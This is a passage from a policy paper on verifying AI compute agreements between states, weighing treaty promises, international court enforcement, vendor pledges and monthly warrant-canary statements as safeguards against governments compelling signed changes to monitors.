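*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, similarly proposes using off-the-shelf parts and never relying on hardware signing keys as the only defence. This is probably the safest approach for states that cannot rule out compelled signing, because one compelled signature would no longer be enough to defeat the monitoring.

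### Promises between states

The two states could also promise by treaty not to order changes to the monitors. Governments have made weaker statements than this. In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that states should seek to prevent harmful hidden functions in technology products. In 2020 China proposed that companies should not install backdoors to obtain users' data illegally. The UN norm is voluntary, and the word "illegally" in China's proposal could still allow a backdoor that a government has authorised.

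A treaty could be stricter, but someone would have to enforce it. The International Court of Justice can hear a case between states only if both consent. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never given it. The treaty could include consent for disputes over the monitors, but a judgment might still do little to help a vendor. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a judgment of the international court did not bind Texas's courts without an act of Congress.

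The treaty partner's practical remedy is to retaliate or withdraw, but it must first discover the order. The promise therefore depends on the logs and inspections that are supposed to reveal a breach. The promise might still help inside the government, where officials who opposed an order could argue that issuing it would break the treaty.

### Vendor pledges and lapsing notices

More than 30 technology companies, including Microsoft and Facebook, promised in the 2018 Cybersecurity Tech Accord not to help governments attack "innocent citizens and enterprises". That promise might not cover a targeted update, because a government that ordered one would probably say that its target was not innocent.

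The ACLU suggests a more precise pledge, in which a company publicly states that its signature means that, to the best of its knowledge, an update contains no malware. An order to sign malware would then force the company to lie to its customers, which would strengthen its free-speech argument in an American court. A Chinese vendor would gain little from the same pledge, because it has no dependable court in which to make that argument.

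Customers would struggle to enforce a vendor's pledge. A company that obeys a section 702 directive is immune from American lawsuits for doing so, and American contract law often excuses a party when a government order prevents it from keeping a promise. The treaty partner could ask the vendor to deposit money in a third country and forfeit it if inspectors found a signed image missing from the log. This would give the vendor a stronger reason to fight an order, but a determined government could reimburse the vendor.

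In a more regular form of warrant canary, every key holder would declare each month, in a signed and dated statement, that it had signed nothing outside the public log. If an order arrived, the holder would stop issuing the statements, and the inspecting state would notice that one was missing. This relies on the difference between forbidding a company to speak and forcing it to keep saying something false. American courts do not appear to have settled whether the government can force a company to keep making a false statement to protect a secret order.

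Legislatures can also ban such notices. In 2015 Australia made it a crime to disclose whether a certain kind of warrant for journalists' data exists, including by saying that none does. A Chinese key holder would probably keep signing the monthly statement because stopping could count as revealing a state secret.

False alarms would also be common. If each of five holders had a 1% chance of missing a monthly notice through illness or a computer fault, the chance of at least one missing notice in a year would be 45%. The treaty should therefore let a missing notice trigger an inspection but not end the agreement. Otherwise a state that wanted to leave could end the agreement by ordering one of its own holders to stay silent.
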